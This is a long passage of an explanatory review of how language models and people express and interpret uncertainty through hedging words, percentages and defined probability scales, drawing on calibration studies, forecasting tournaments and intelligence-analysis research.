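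A user could still learn the order of a model's hedges if, for example, "probably" always went with higher confidence than "possibly". Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges by average confidence and compared the rankings between datasets. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.68 or higher for 11 of the 13 models, but much of this agreement came from sentences with no hedge, which tended to rank at the top. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the correlation fell for 11 models. The table gives both correlations for eight of the models, along with the dictionary errors.

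| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other dataset | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
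| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

With most of these models, a user can learn more from whether an answer is hedged than from which hedge it uses. Larger models in a family usually had smaller errors, but their hedges were no easier to tell apart. Telling four of the models that they had excellent self-awareness pushed the hedges' values even closer together.

Some of the instability may come from the experiment itself. The prompt asked for a hedged answer, and models sometimes hedged even at full confidence. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in fizzy drinks was "likely" carbon dioxide, with an internal confidence of 1. The software that detected hedges also counted "often" in a sentence about algae, where the word described frequency, not uncertainty.

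The average confidence behind a hedging word can differ between hard and easy questions even when the model's rule for using the word stays the same. Suppose a model writes "probably" whenever its confidence is between 0.5 and 1. On hard questions, most of those cases will be near 0.55, and on easy ones, near 0.95. This misleads the user as much as a changing rule would, but the cause is that the word covers too wide a range.

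A year earlier, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, built the same kind of dictionary from accuracy. They defined the value of a hedge as the percentage of answers containing it that were correct. For example, GPT-4o marked 31 answers as "fairly certain" and 20 of them were right, giving the hedge a value of 64.5%. This dictionary is more useful to a reader, who wants to know whether the answer is true. It also catches confident errors that sampling misses.

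Across seven models and seven datasets, the average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points when the dictionary and the new questions came from the same dataset, and 17.7 points when they came from different datasets. The order of the hedges was also unstable, with an average rank correlation of 0.21.

Liu, Zong and colleagues also asked the models for a percentage, and the average error was 16.6 points. Hedges had a smaller error on familiar questions, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers used correct answers to work out what each hedge was worth and took the percentages at face value. A similar correction, such as reading a model's "90%" as 70% if it was right 70% of the time when it said that, might have reduced the error for percentages as well.

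### Turning numbers into words and back

Models might misuse hedges because they interpret the words differently from people. Researchers can test this by asking models about the words directly, without measuring the models' own confidence. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked what chance from 0 to 100 each stood for. They compared the replies with averages from 20 older studies of people.

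The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other words higher probabilities than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. People's estimates for that word vary widely, and so did the models'. If a model uses "possible" for a 51% chance and a reader takes it as 37%, the reader's estimate is 14 points too low even if the model's is perfect.

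That example assumes that a model uses a word for the same probability when writing as when reading. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving each model a number and asking for the word or short phrase that described it best. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If 73 becomes "likely" and "likely" becomes 75, the error is 2. They repeated this 150 times for each model.

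A model that ignored the input and always ended at 50 would have an average error of 25. Even a perfectly consistent model would still have some error if it used few hedging words. If its answers take only k evenly spaced values, each value covers a band 100/k wide, and the average distance from a point in the band to its middle is a quarter of that width, or 25/k. With five words, the average error is at least 5 points.

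GPT-5.5 used 15 different values, so its lowest possible error was 1.7. Its actual error was 4.5, compared with 4.6 for GPT-5, 6.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.5. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error of 15.0, and four models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Mistral-7B, did worse than if they had always answered 50. Mistral-7B's results were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

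The test measures only consistency. A model that used "likely" for 20% and translated it back to 20% would pass. The test also takes the words out of context, even though context affects how models interpret them. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it was attached to a statement they believed. People do this too, but the effect was much larger in the models.

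Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested hedging words in a setting closer to real use. They simulated a forecasting system that predicts events such as floods or cancer, and gave nine language models 100 of its probability estimates for each event. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". On a scale from 0 to 1, models scored higher for using stronger phrases for higher values and lost marks for leaving phrases unused.

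GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood and always chose the same phrase for the same input. Most of the other models were small, and the best of them, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. No model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Scores did not improve when the prompt stated the exact figures so that the models didn't have to work them out from the list. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that models have trouble with the wording rather than the statistics.

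The low uncertainty scores are partly due to the test itself. All the simulated forecasts were fairly precise. Even in the least precise ones, the estimates for a 55% chance varied by only about 7 points around their average, so a model that never chose "completely uncertain" was arguably right but lost points. When the researchers measured uncertainty by how widely the estimates varied, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The likelihood result is more relevant to short answers, because an answer like "probably 1869" needs a word for how likely it is and has no room for another about how firm that estimate is.

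### Hedges, abstention and numbers compared

A model may also express doubt better in one form than in another. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compared three forms in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using 450 short logic puzzles. In one puzzle, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box. Because logic determines how much doubt is appropriate, the researchers didn't need sampling or a list of correct facts.

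The model consistently expressed certainty when the story settled the matter. When the story left the matter open, how often the model wrongly expressed certainty depended on the form of the answer: 14% of the time when it completed a sentence in words ("It is" or "It might be"), 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a confidence score from 1 to 5. The study also traced the model's hedging to a small set of internal features.

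The 80% probably overstates how poorly the model expresses doubt in numbers. The researchers asked how confident it was about the answer to the yes/no question without first having it give an answer, so by scoring its confidence as 5 it might have meant that it was certain the story left the matter open. They also counted every score below 5 as uncertain, so the experiment didn't test percentages. In the version with words, they began the sentence for the model ("The stamp…"), which left it little to do but choose a verb. The experiment does show that one model can express doubt in words and fail to express it as a number on the same puzzle, so a developer can't assume that a model that hedges well will also give good percentages.

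### Agreements and disagreements between the studies

Liu and Cohan, like Liu, Zong and colleagues, find that what a user learns about a model's hedges on one kind of question transfers poorly to another. When the dataset changed, the average error across models rose from about 0.12 to 0.20 in the first study and from 8 to 18 points in the second. This agreement carries some weight because the studies use different measures, which can give different results. A mistake that a model repeats every time counts as full confidence in one study and as a wrong answer in the other.

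The two studies seem to disagree about whether hedges keep their order. One found rank correlations of 0.68 or more for most models, while the other found an average of 0.21. Most of this difference probably comes from the sentences without hedges. Once Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the median for their 13 models was 0.39. Different models and questions could explain the rest.

GPT-5 can turn a number into a word and recover the number to within 5 points on average, yet its hedges were off by 0.26 when Liu and Cohan moved from one dataset to another. The two errors aren't directly comparable, and the tasks differ in where the number comes from. Petridis and colleagues supplied it, while Liu and Cohan left the model to estimate its own certainty. Large models therefore probably have less trouble with vocabulary than with estimating their own confidence or using it to choose a word.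 For small models such as Mistral-7B, the vocabulary itself is a problem, which fits Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' conclusion about wording.

Researchers could separate these explanations by telling a model how often it had repeated its answer ("you gave this date in 14 of 20 attempts") and asking it to hedge accordingly. If each hedge then indicated the same level of confidence across subjects, the problem would be in how the model detects or uses its own confidence.

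GPT-5's poor result may also be partly due to limited reasoning, because Liu and Cohan turned reasoning off, or down to the minimum where they couldn't turn it off. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* cites two studies in which reasoning models were significantly better at expressing their confidence. A model that reasons before it gives a one-line answer might therefore hedge more faithfully than these results suggest.

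The studies also disagree about the direction of the error. Petridis and colleagues found that models attach higher numbers to most hedging words than people do, which implies that readers will infer a lower probability from a hedge than the model attaches to it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared their models' choice of phrases with expert definitions and found that the models tended to overstate how likely events were. Their models were mostly small and had only seven phrases to choose from, and expert definitions differ from ordinary people's average replies. GPT-5.4 overstated likelihood by only about one percentage point, so a developer using a large model has little reason to correct for it.

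## How many levels of confidence a short answer needs

A developer who wants a model to hedge consistently could give it a fixed list of phrases and a rule for when to use each one. The shortest list has two entries, such as a bare "1869" and "Probably 1869". A longer one might add "almost certainly" and "possibly", and whole percentages offer 101 choices. Extra levels let the model describe its confidence more precisely, but they also give users more to learn. To see how much precision a short list loses, we can assume for now that the model's confidence is calibrated and that readers know exactly what each phrase stands for. Real readers don't know this, but the assumption separates errors caused by rounding from errors caused by misreading.

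### The cost of rounding

A model might have five phrases, each covering a fifth of the scale from 0 to 1, with "probably" covering 0.6 to 0.8. A reader who sees "probably" can't tell where in that range the answer falls, so her best guess, r, is the midpoint, 0.7. If the true chance, p, is 0.62, her guess is too high by 0.08. The expected loss is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², so rounding adds 0.08², or 0.0064.

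To find the average cost, let w be the width of a level and e the gap between the true chance and the midpoint. If confidence is spread evenly within the level, e is equally likely to be anywhere from −w/2 to w/2, and the average of its square is

(1/w) ∫ e² de = w²/12

If a scale has K equal levels, each level has a width of 1/K, so the average loss is 1/(12K²). With K = 1, the reader gets no signal and gives every answer a 50% chance of being right, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The third column of the table shows how much of that loss each scale removes.

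| Levels (K) | Average added loss | Share of the no-signal cost removed | Maximum information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0208 | 75% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 89% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 96% | 2.3 |
| 7 | 0.0017 | 98% | 2.8 |
| 101 | 0.000008 | 99.99% | 6.7 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few levels. Moving from two levels to three saves about 0.012, while moving from seven to 101 saves less than 0.002. For comparison, the bare "1869" in the Suez example added 0.09.

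The last column is log₂ K, the most information, in bits, that one phrase can give a reader about the model's confidence. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. A scale reaches its maximum only if the model uses all the levels equally often. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged about one answer in six, so the presence or absence of a hedge carried at most 0.65 bits.

One bit can still be enough for a particular decision. If a user looks up every answer that is less than 80% likely to be right, she only needs the model to hedge those answers and no others. But a quiz player and a museum curator have different thresholds, and the model usually has no information about which of them is asking. With three equal levels, the top one runs from 67% to 100%, which is too wide for a curator who prints only dates that are at least 95% certain.

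### Rounding real forecasts

The table assumes that a model's confidence is evenly spread and perfectly calibrated. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much rounding reduced the accuracy of real judgments. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament run by the Good Judgment Project. The 380 questions concerned world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date, and the volunteers answered in percentages.

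The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the level that a vaguer phrase would imply. "We believe" and similar verbs mean only that something is more likely than not, which gives two levels. Low, moderate and high confidence give three. US intelligence agencies have lists of seven probability phrases, and the researchers tried an older list with equal levels and the current one with unequal levels. For each question, they calculated how much the rounding worsened the Brier score. The table also gives separate figures for "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers each year.

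| Scale | All, mean | All, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |
| 3 levels | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| 7 equal levels | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| 7 unequal levels | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |

For forecasters as a whole, the losses shrink quickly as levels are added, as the formula predicts, but they are roughly twice as large as predicted. If confidence were evenly spread, the unavoidable loss would average 0.167, so two levels would worsen the score by 12.5% and three by 5.6%. But real forecasts cluster near the ends of the scale (19% were exactly 0% or 100%), far from the midpoints of wide levels.

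The median increase of 141.7% is a better guide to a typical question than the average of 562%. The 562% is an average of percentages, one per question, and questions with tiny original scores can dominate it. For example, if a superforecaster gives a 98% chance to something that then happens, her Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding to two levels turns her 98% into 75% and her score into 0.0625, more than 150 times as high, although the absolute change is small. Applying the 562% to the superforecasters' average score of 0.093 would misleadingly give 0.62, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%.

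Low starting scores are one reason why the best forecasters lose most. Another is that their fine distinctions mean more. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out how much rounding changes the score when forecasts may be imperfect. If each level stands for the average of the forecasts in it, the added loss is

2C − V

Here V is the variance of the forecasts within a level, and C is their covariance with the outcomes, which measures how much higher forecasts go with events that happen. For calibrated forecasts C equals V, so rounding worsens the score by V, which is w²/12 if the forecasts are evenly spread. If the differences within a level are pure noise, C is zero and rounding improves the score by V. Rounding breaks even at C = V/2, so it hurts only if, within a level, events forecast 10 points higher are on average more than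 5 points more likely to happen.

The tournament results fit this account. Rounding superforecasters' forecasts to seven equal levels made them less accurate in every part of the scale, with average losses ranging from 1.8% in the middle to 85.8% at the two ends. Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts improved the median score by 0.5%. Many of those forecasts were probably overconfident, and rounding pulled them back towards the middle.

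Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many levels forecasters could use before finer distinctions brought no detectable gain. The average superforecaster could reliably use 11.3 levels. The average across questions was 6.1, but the number was above seven for 42% of questions. Forecasters with an hour of training in probability tended to use more levels reliably, while education and numeracy made no clear difference after controlling for forecasting skill.

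These results apply only loosely to an AI's short answers. The questions were about events an average of 76 days ahead, and uncertainty about the future differs from uncertainty about, say, a historical date. Friedman and colleagues expect people to make finer distinctions about the present and past than about the future, but had no data to test this. The forecasters also gave numbers, which were then rounded, and never used the phrases themselves. Rounding always matches a number to the right phrase, whereas a person choosing between "likely" and "very likely" may pick the wrong one, and a reader may misunderstand it. Using words therefore probably loses more accuracy than these results show.

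### Where to put the levels

*Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for US intelligence analysts, defines seven levels of likelihood. "Almost certain" covers 95–99%, "very likely" 80–95%, "likely" 55–80% and "roughly even chance" 45–55%, and three matching levels cover probabilities below 45%. The levels are narrowest at the ends and widest on either side of the middle.

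The unequal scale is a poor design if confidence is spread evenly. It adds an average of about 0.0033 to the expected loss, as much as five equal levels would, mainly because "likely" and "unlikely" cover such wide ranges. But it does well on forecasts near 0 and 1. If something has a 98% chance, a seven-level equal scale rounds it to 93% and adds 0.0026 to the expected loss, while "almost certain", read as 97%, adds 0.0001. In the tournament, most forecasts had a higher loss on the unequal scale than on the equal one, but the unequal scale's average loss was lower.

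*Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) gives a general rule for placing levels. One of its examples is a referee who knows that some footballers foul more than others but can remember only a few categories of player. When there are many levels, their density around a given probability should be proportional to the cube root of the product of how common that probability is and how heavily an error there is penalized. The Brier score penalizes an error of a given size equally everywhere, so only frequency matters. Where answers are eight times as common, levels should be half as wide.

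A language model that is usually right therefore needs narrower levels near the top. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers have a confidence spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, and the rest are spread evenly below 0.8. If the model is calibrated, it gets 80% of its answers right. With seven equal levels, the average loss is 0.0018. With four equal levels below 0.8 and three above, it falls to 0.0010. With one level below 0.8 and six above, it rises to 0.0107, because the few doubtful answers all share one level. The cube root in the rule helps avoid putting too many levels near the top.

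The reduction from 0.0018 to 0.0010 is tiny and, on the Brier score alone, would hardly justify a longer list of phrases. The better argument for fine levels near the top is that some users care about the error rate. Confusing 99% with 90% adds no more to the expected Brier score than confusing 59% with 50%, but someone copying 100 dates into a catalogue would expect one mistake at 99% and ten at 90%.

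### How many levels models use

Models leave most of a percentage scale unused. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, maths and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common made up 78% to 92% of its replies. The numbers carried 0.95 to 1.88 bits of information, about as much as two to four equally used levels would. Between 89% and 97% of the replies were multiples of five, compared with 74% of the forecasts in the tournament.

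Other studies found that models use few levels of confidence. In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found that models asked for a number used at most 11 levels, while the worded scale offered six. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on yes/no tasks and found that they used between one level (GPT-5 Nano) and 13.

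Sun and colleagues see this as a problem for companies that let a model handle the cases it is sure of and send the rest to staff. If the less sure half of the cases all share one confidence value, no cut-off will select the surest 70%. The researchers produced finer scores by asking each model ten narrower questions per case and combining the answers statistically. The extra levels make a cut-off easier to place but don't necessarily add information. On one test of logical inference, GPT-4o-mini went from two levels to 228, but its scores separated the two classes of case about as well as before (0.966 against 0.963, where 1 is perfect). On a reading test, GPT-4.1-mini went from six levels to 184, and the same measure fell from 0.976 to 0.772.

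Changing the scale may help a little. Dai and Wang found that confidence scored from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence scored from 0 to 100 for every model they tried, while 0 to 5 was worst. For GPT-5.2, their measure of efficiency, where 1 means no information lost, was 0.95 on the 0–20 scale, 0.92 on 0–100 and 0.84 on 0–5. The 0–5 scale may have done badly partly because they counted an answer as confident only if it scored above a cut-off of 90% or 95% of the scale, which only a 5 does.

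Inaccurate confidence numbers do more damage than having too few levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those. A reader who believed it would be overconfident by 21 points, which adds 0.044 to the expected loss on those answers, or 0.030 averaged over all questions. A calibrated model that used two levels instead of a continuous scale would add only 0.021.

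Estimating confidence from repeated answers also limits how many levels are worth having. If a model gives an answer with probability p, estimating p from 20 samples has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/20, which averages 0.008 if p is evenly spread between 0 and 1. Rounding to three levels adds about the same amount of error, and rounding to five adds less than half as much. A developer who relies on 20 samples would gain almost nothing from more than five to seven levels.

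### A precise number and how firm it is

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis argues against rounding even when an estimate is shaky. People often turn "12%" into "10%" or "pretty unlikely" because they don't want to seem surer than they are. Lewis objects that this loses information and still doesn't tell the listener how shaky the estimate is. Rounding 12% to 10% also makes the figure a sixth lower, and that error carries over into any calculation that uses it. He recommends giving the exact figure and saying how firm it is. For example, a forecaster could put the chance of a famine at 12% and add that five more hours of research would probably move the figure by six points.

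Lewis argues that a loss from rounding is still a loss even when it is too small to detect. He is responding to the objection that only the best forecasters can make such fine distinctions. Someone who can't reliably tell 42% from 43% may still be right slightly more often than not about which is higher. Stephenson and colleagues' formula shows that rounding can help when forecasts are overconfident, so Lewis goes too far when he says that removing digits should never improve a forecast that contains some information. But correcting the overconfidence directly, by reading a model's "95%" as 85% if such answers have been right 85% of the time, would help more and keep the fine distinctions.

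In a very short answer, the number Lewis proposes adds no length, because "60%" is no longer than "probably", but the statement of firmness needs another clause, which may be longer than the answer. Lewis accepts "a modest cost of verbiage" and agrees that some cases don't merit it. For example, a friend going into town can say she'll be back in a quarter of an hour without adding a margin of error.

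Firmness also adds little to most factual answers. Expected loss depends only on the chance that the answer is right, not on how firm that estimate is. Firmness can help a reader decide whether to research further, but anyone who is 60% sure of the Suez date already knows that a minute with an encyclopaedia would settle it. It is more useful for forecasts, which nobody can look up.

Two measures of doubt in one sentence can also confuse readers. For that reason, ODNI forbids analysts to combine a likelihood with a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models also have trouble with the second measure.

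Without a statement of how firm the estimate is, though, a reader may take "62%" as the result of a careful calculation. Rounding to the nearest five points reduces that risk and adds very little to the expected loss, at most 0.0006 and about 0.0002 on average. A model with 62% confidence in 1869 can therefore answer "1869, about 60% sure".

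## How people read probability words, percentages and ranges

The rounding losses above are small partly because they are calculated on the assumption that readers know exactly what each phrase means. In 1951, American intelligence officials discovered that this assumption can fail badly. They had issued an estimate saying that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the other man, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

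Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what probability they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent wrote that this shook him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because people who had worked on the sentence together had failed to communicate even with one another.

Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five levels of likelihood to numbers. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. Kent dropped an earlier draft with 11 levels because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and words could not convey them. Some colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom he called the "poets", thought that fixed definitions gave language a false precision. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, though US intelligence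 now uses ODNI's seven levels.

### What the words mean on average

Most probability words have fairly stable average meanings. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected 20 studies in which students, doctors, science writers and others gave numbers for 52 expressions. The averages for most expressions varied only modestly from study to study. "Certain" averaged 95% and "impossible" 1%. Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%.

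The main exception was "possible", which people interpreted differently. The study averages for "possible" ranged from 27% to 55%, compared with 62% to 80% for "probable". Kent had already noticed that people use "possible" to mean either that something isn't ruled out, with no odds implied, or that it has a low probability, somewhere below "probable".

People can use "possible" for an outcome they also consider almost impossible. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) recalls describing to students a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. He asked them to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win…", and about 80% wrote $1,000. When he asked them to complete "it is almost impossible to win…", they wrote $1,000 again. An AI answer of "Possibly 1869" therefore gives the reader very little information about how likely 1869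 is to be correct.

Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* that most positive expressions are closer to 50% in meaning than their negative counterparts. So if readers take "likely" to mean 70%, they will probably take "unlikely" to mean less than 30%.

### How much readers differ

Average interpretations can be stable even when individuals disagree widely, and a model's answer goes to one person at a time. Teigen's (2022) review of this research, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reports that people's interpretations differ more than most of them realise. In one study it cites, readings of "not certain" ranged from 5% to 70%.

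How much readers disagree depends heavily on the phrase. In the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, a survey with 2,091 responses, the middle half of the readings for "likely" fell between 65% and 75%. The middle half fell between 1% and 5% for "almost no chance" and were all exactly 50% for "about even". Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, an older survey of intelligence analysts, found general agreement on "probable" and its near equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions.

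The largest open dataset, Adam Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026), comes from an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave percentages for 19 phrases. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that "realistic possibility" had the widest spread, even though British officials define it as a 40–50% chance. People split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveys the higher probability. Differences between groups were tiny by comparison. Americans gave numbers only about 1.03 times as high as British people did, so adjusting a model's hedges to the user's country would achieve almost nothing.

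The participants chose to take a quiz about probability words, so they probably think about these words more than most people do. More than half of their estimates were multiples of 10, which suggests that many readers don't have an exact number in mind.

### How the subject changes the reading

People interpret probability words partly by how likely they already think the event is. In experiments from 1986, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found that readers give the same phrase a higher number when the event is common. "A chance of snow" therefore suggests a higher probability in January than in October. Adjusting for the season is sensible if the speaker hasn't done so, but a good forecast already accounts for it, so the reader counts it twice. Readers can make the same mistake with a model's hedges. If "probably" in a model's answer means 70%, and a reader who finds the answer plausible raises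 that to 85%, her extra confidence is justified only if she has information the model lacked.

Readers also assign a higher probability to the same word when the outcome is worse. Bonnefon (2006) attributes this to tact, since speakers use probability words to soften unwelcome statements as well as to give odds. Teigen's review describes doctors who say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise this tact, but those who have learned to adjust for it will overestimate the risk when a speaker uses "possibly" literally.

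When a question has many possible answers, people may call one "likely" even if its probability is below 50%. Teigen and his colleagues showed people a distribution of possible costs for a road project and asked whether a cost between 100 and 110 million was likely. That range was in the middle of the distribution and had a 16% chance, but 79% of participants called it likely. Few called costs at either end likely, although those also had a 16% chance. People seem to call a value likely when it is typical of what they expect.

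When an answer is a date or quantity, a reader may take "Probably 1869" to mean that 1869 is the best single guess. That would be true even if the model gave 1869 a 30% chance and spread the other 70% over a dozen other years. "1869, about 30% sure" rules out that misreading.

Adding a word for certainty can backfire too. Teigen's group found that people trusted a plain statement that Jack has two cars more than a statement that it is certain he has two. The word "certain" may lead readers to think that somebody has disputed the claim, or that the number is an estimate or a minimum. When a model's confidence in the Suez date is very high, its answer should just be "1869".

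### The direction of a phrase

"There is a small chance" and "it is unlikely" can describe the same probability, but the first makes the reader think about the event happening and the second about it not happening. Teigen calls this property directionality, and he and Wibecke Brun devised a test for it in which people finish a sentence with a reason. After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because…", people gave reasons for a rise, such as growing demand. After "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because…", they gave reasons against one, such as new oil fields. People disagree about what numbers such phrases mean but hardly ever about their direction.

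Whether a phrase suggests that something will or won't happen can even matter more to people than the probability it conveys. Teigen described two forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that oil would reach $20 and one who said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that oil did reach $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right, and two-thirds chose the first. They preferred the forecaster whose words suggested the correct outcome, although his probability was apparently lower and therefore less accurate.

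The choice of phrase also affects decisions. Teigen and Brun described a medical treatment as either having "some possibility" of helping or being "quite uncertain" to help. Nearly three times as many people endorsed the treatment when they read the first description, even though a separate group gave the two phrases the same probability (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019, *Verbal probabilities*).

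Percentages suggest a course of action less strongly than words do. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), 258 people imagined a financial adviser telling a client that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. The client did not invest. Participants found the adviser more credible with the number if the stock then rose, and with "unlikely" if it fell. For high probabilities, "likely" and "about a 70% chance" made him equally credible. In a second experiment, people found words clearer about what the adviser recommended and numbers clearer about the probability.

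Most hedged answers from a model emphasize that the answer may be right, because the model is offering its best guess. The choice between positive and negative wording becomes important when that guess has less than an even chance. Suppose the model gives 1869 a 40% chance. "Possibly 1869" encourages the reader to use the date, while "1869, but that's doubtful" encourages her to check it. A developer who picks either phrase is giving advice, whether or not she means to. "Unlikely" is especially risky in warnings. Marie Juanchich and colleagues, whose work Teigen cites, found that people tend to disregard an outcome when scientists call it unlikely, and pay more attention when scientists say it has a low probability.

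### Speakers prefer words and listeners prefer numbers

Several experiments have found that people like to express their own uncertainty in words but would rather receive other people's in numbers. Ido Erev and Brent Cohen called this the communication preference paradox. Speakers find words easier and more natural, and they worry that a number will look more scientific than it is. A number also makes a mistake easier to prove. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, give the example of lawyers, who explain "reasonable doubt" with other vague phrases such as "firmly convinced" rather than a figure like 90%.

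Teigen notes in a review that the preference for numbers weakens when nobody knows the probability precisely. Reluctance to use numbers can also fade. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put scores out of ten beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts at first resisted using numbers, especially percentages, but they got used to the scores and paid more attention to their own judgements.

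In October 2025, OpenAI told its models to avoid percentages unless someone asked for them. This rule follows the habits of speakers, even though listeners prefer percentages. Speakers may avoid them because a precise mistake is embarrassing, but that reason doesn't apply to a language model. A better reason for the rule would be that the models' percentages are unreliable.

### Words with numbers beside them

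An organisation that wants to keep using probability words can define them in numbers. In reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, "likely" means a chance above 66% and "very likely" a chance above 90%. In a 2012 study, David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the words that way. One group read sentences from the reports with only the words, another could consult the panel's table of definitions, and a third saw the numbers beside each word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

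Readers' best estimates fell within the official range 21% of the time when they saw only the words, 19% when they had the table, and 30% when the numbers were printed beside the words. On average, readers took "likely" to mean 54% and "unlikely" to mean 44%, a difference of only 10 percentage points. In a later study, readers who could click on a link to the table did so about one time in eight. Budescu's group repeated the comparison in 24 countries and again found that printing the numbers beside the words brought readings closer to the definitions.

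Part of the problem is the panel's scale. Its ranges overlap (a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely"), and its extreme phrases cover narrower ranges than they do in ordinary usage. Ho and colleagues built alternative scales from the meanings that American readers gave the words. British readers' estimates fell within these ranges 44% to 50% of the time, compared with 27% for the official ones, and Australian results were similar. But the new ranges were often wider, and wider ranges include more estimates. One of the scales defined "likely" as 40–75%, which matches how people read the word but lets a writer use it for something with only a 40% chance of happening.

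Wintle and colleagues tested ODNI's scale, in which the ranges for different probability words don't overlap. They gave 924 volunteers eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could open the table of definitions, some could hover over a word to see its range, and some saw the range in brackets in the sentence. The researchers measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

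| Format | Average overlap | Best estimate within official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Word, table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Word, range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Word, range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of the readers who could open the table or hover over the word did so, although the instructions told them they could. A company that defines its assistant's "probably" on a help page should therefore expect little benefit. Even when the range appeared in brackets beside the word, 18% of the best estimates fell outside it, so some readers evidently keep their own meaning for a word despite seeing its definition.

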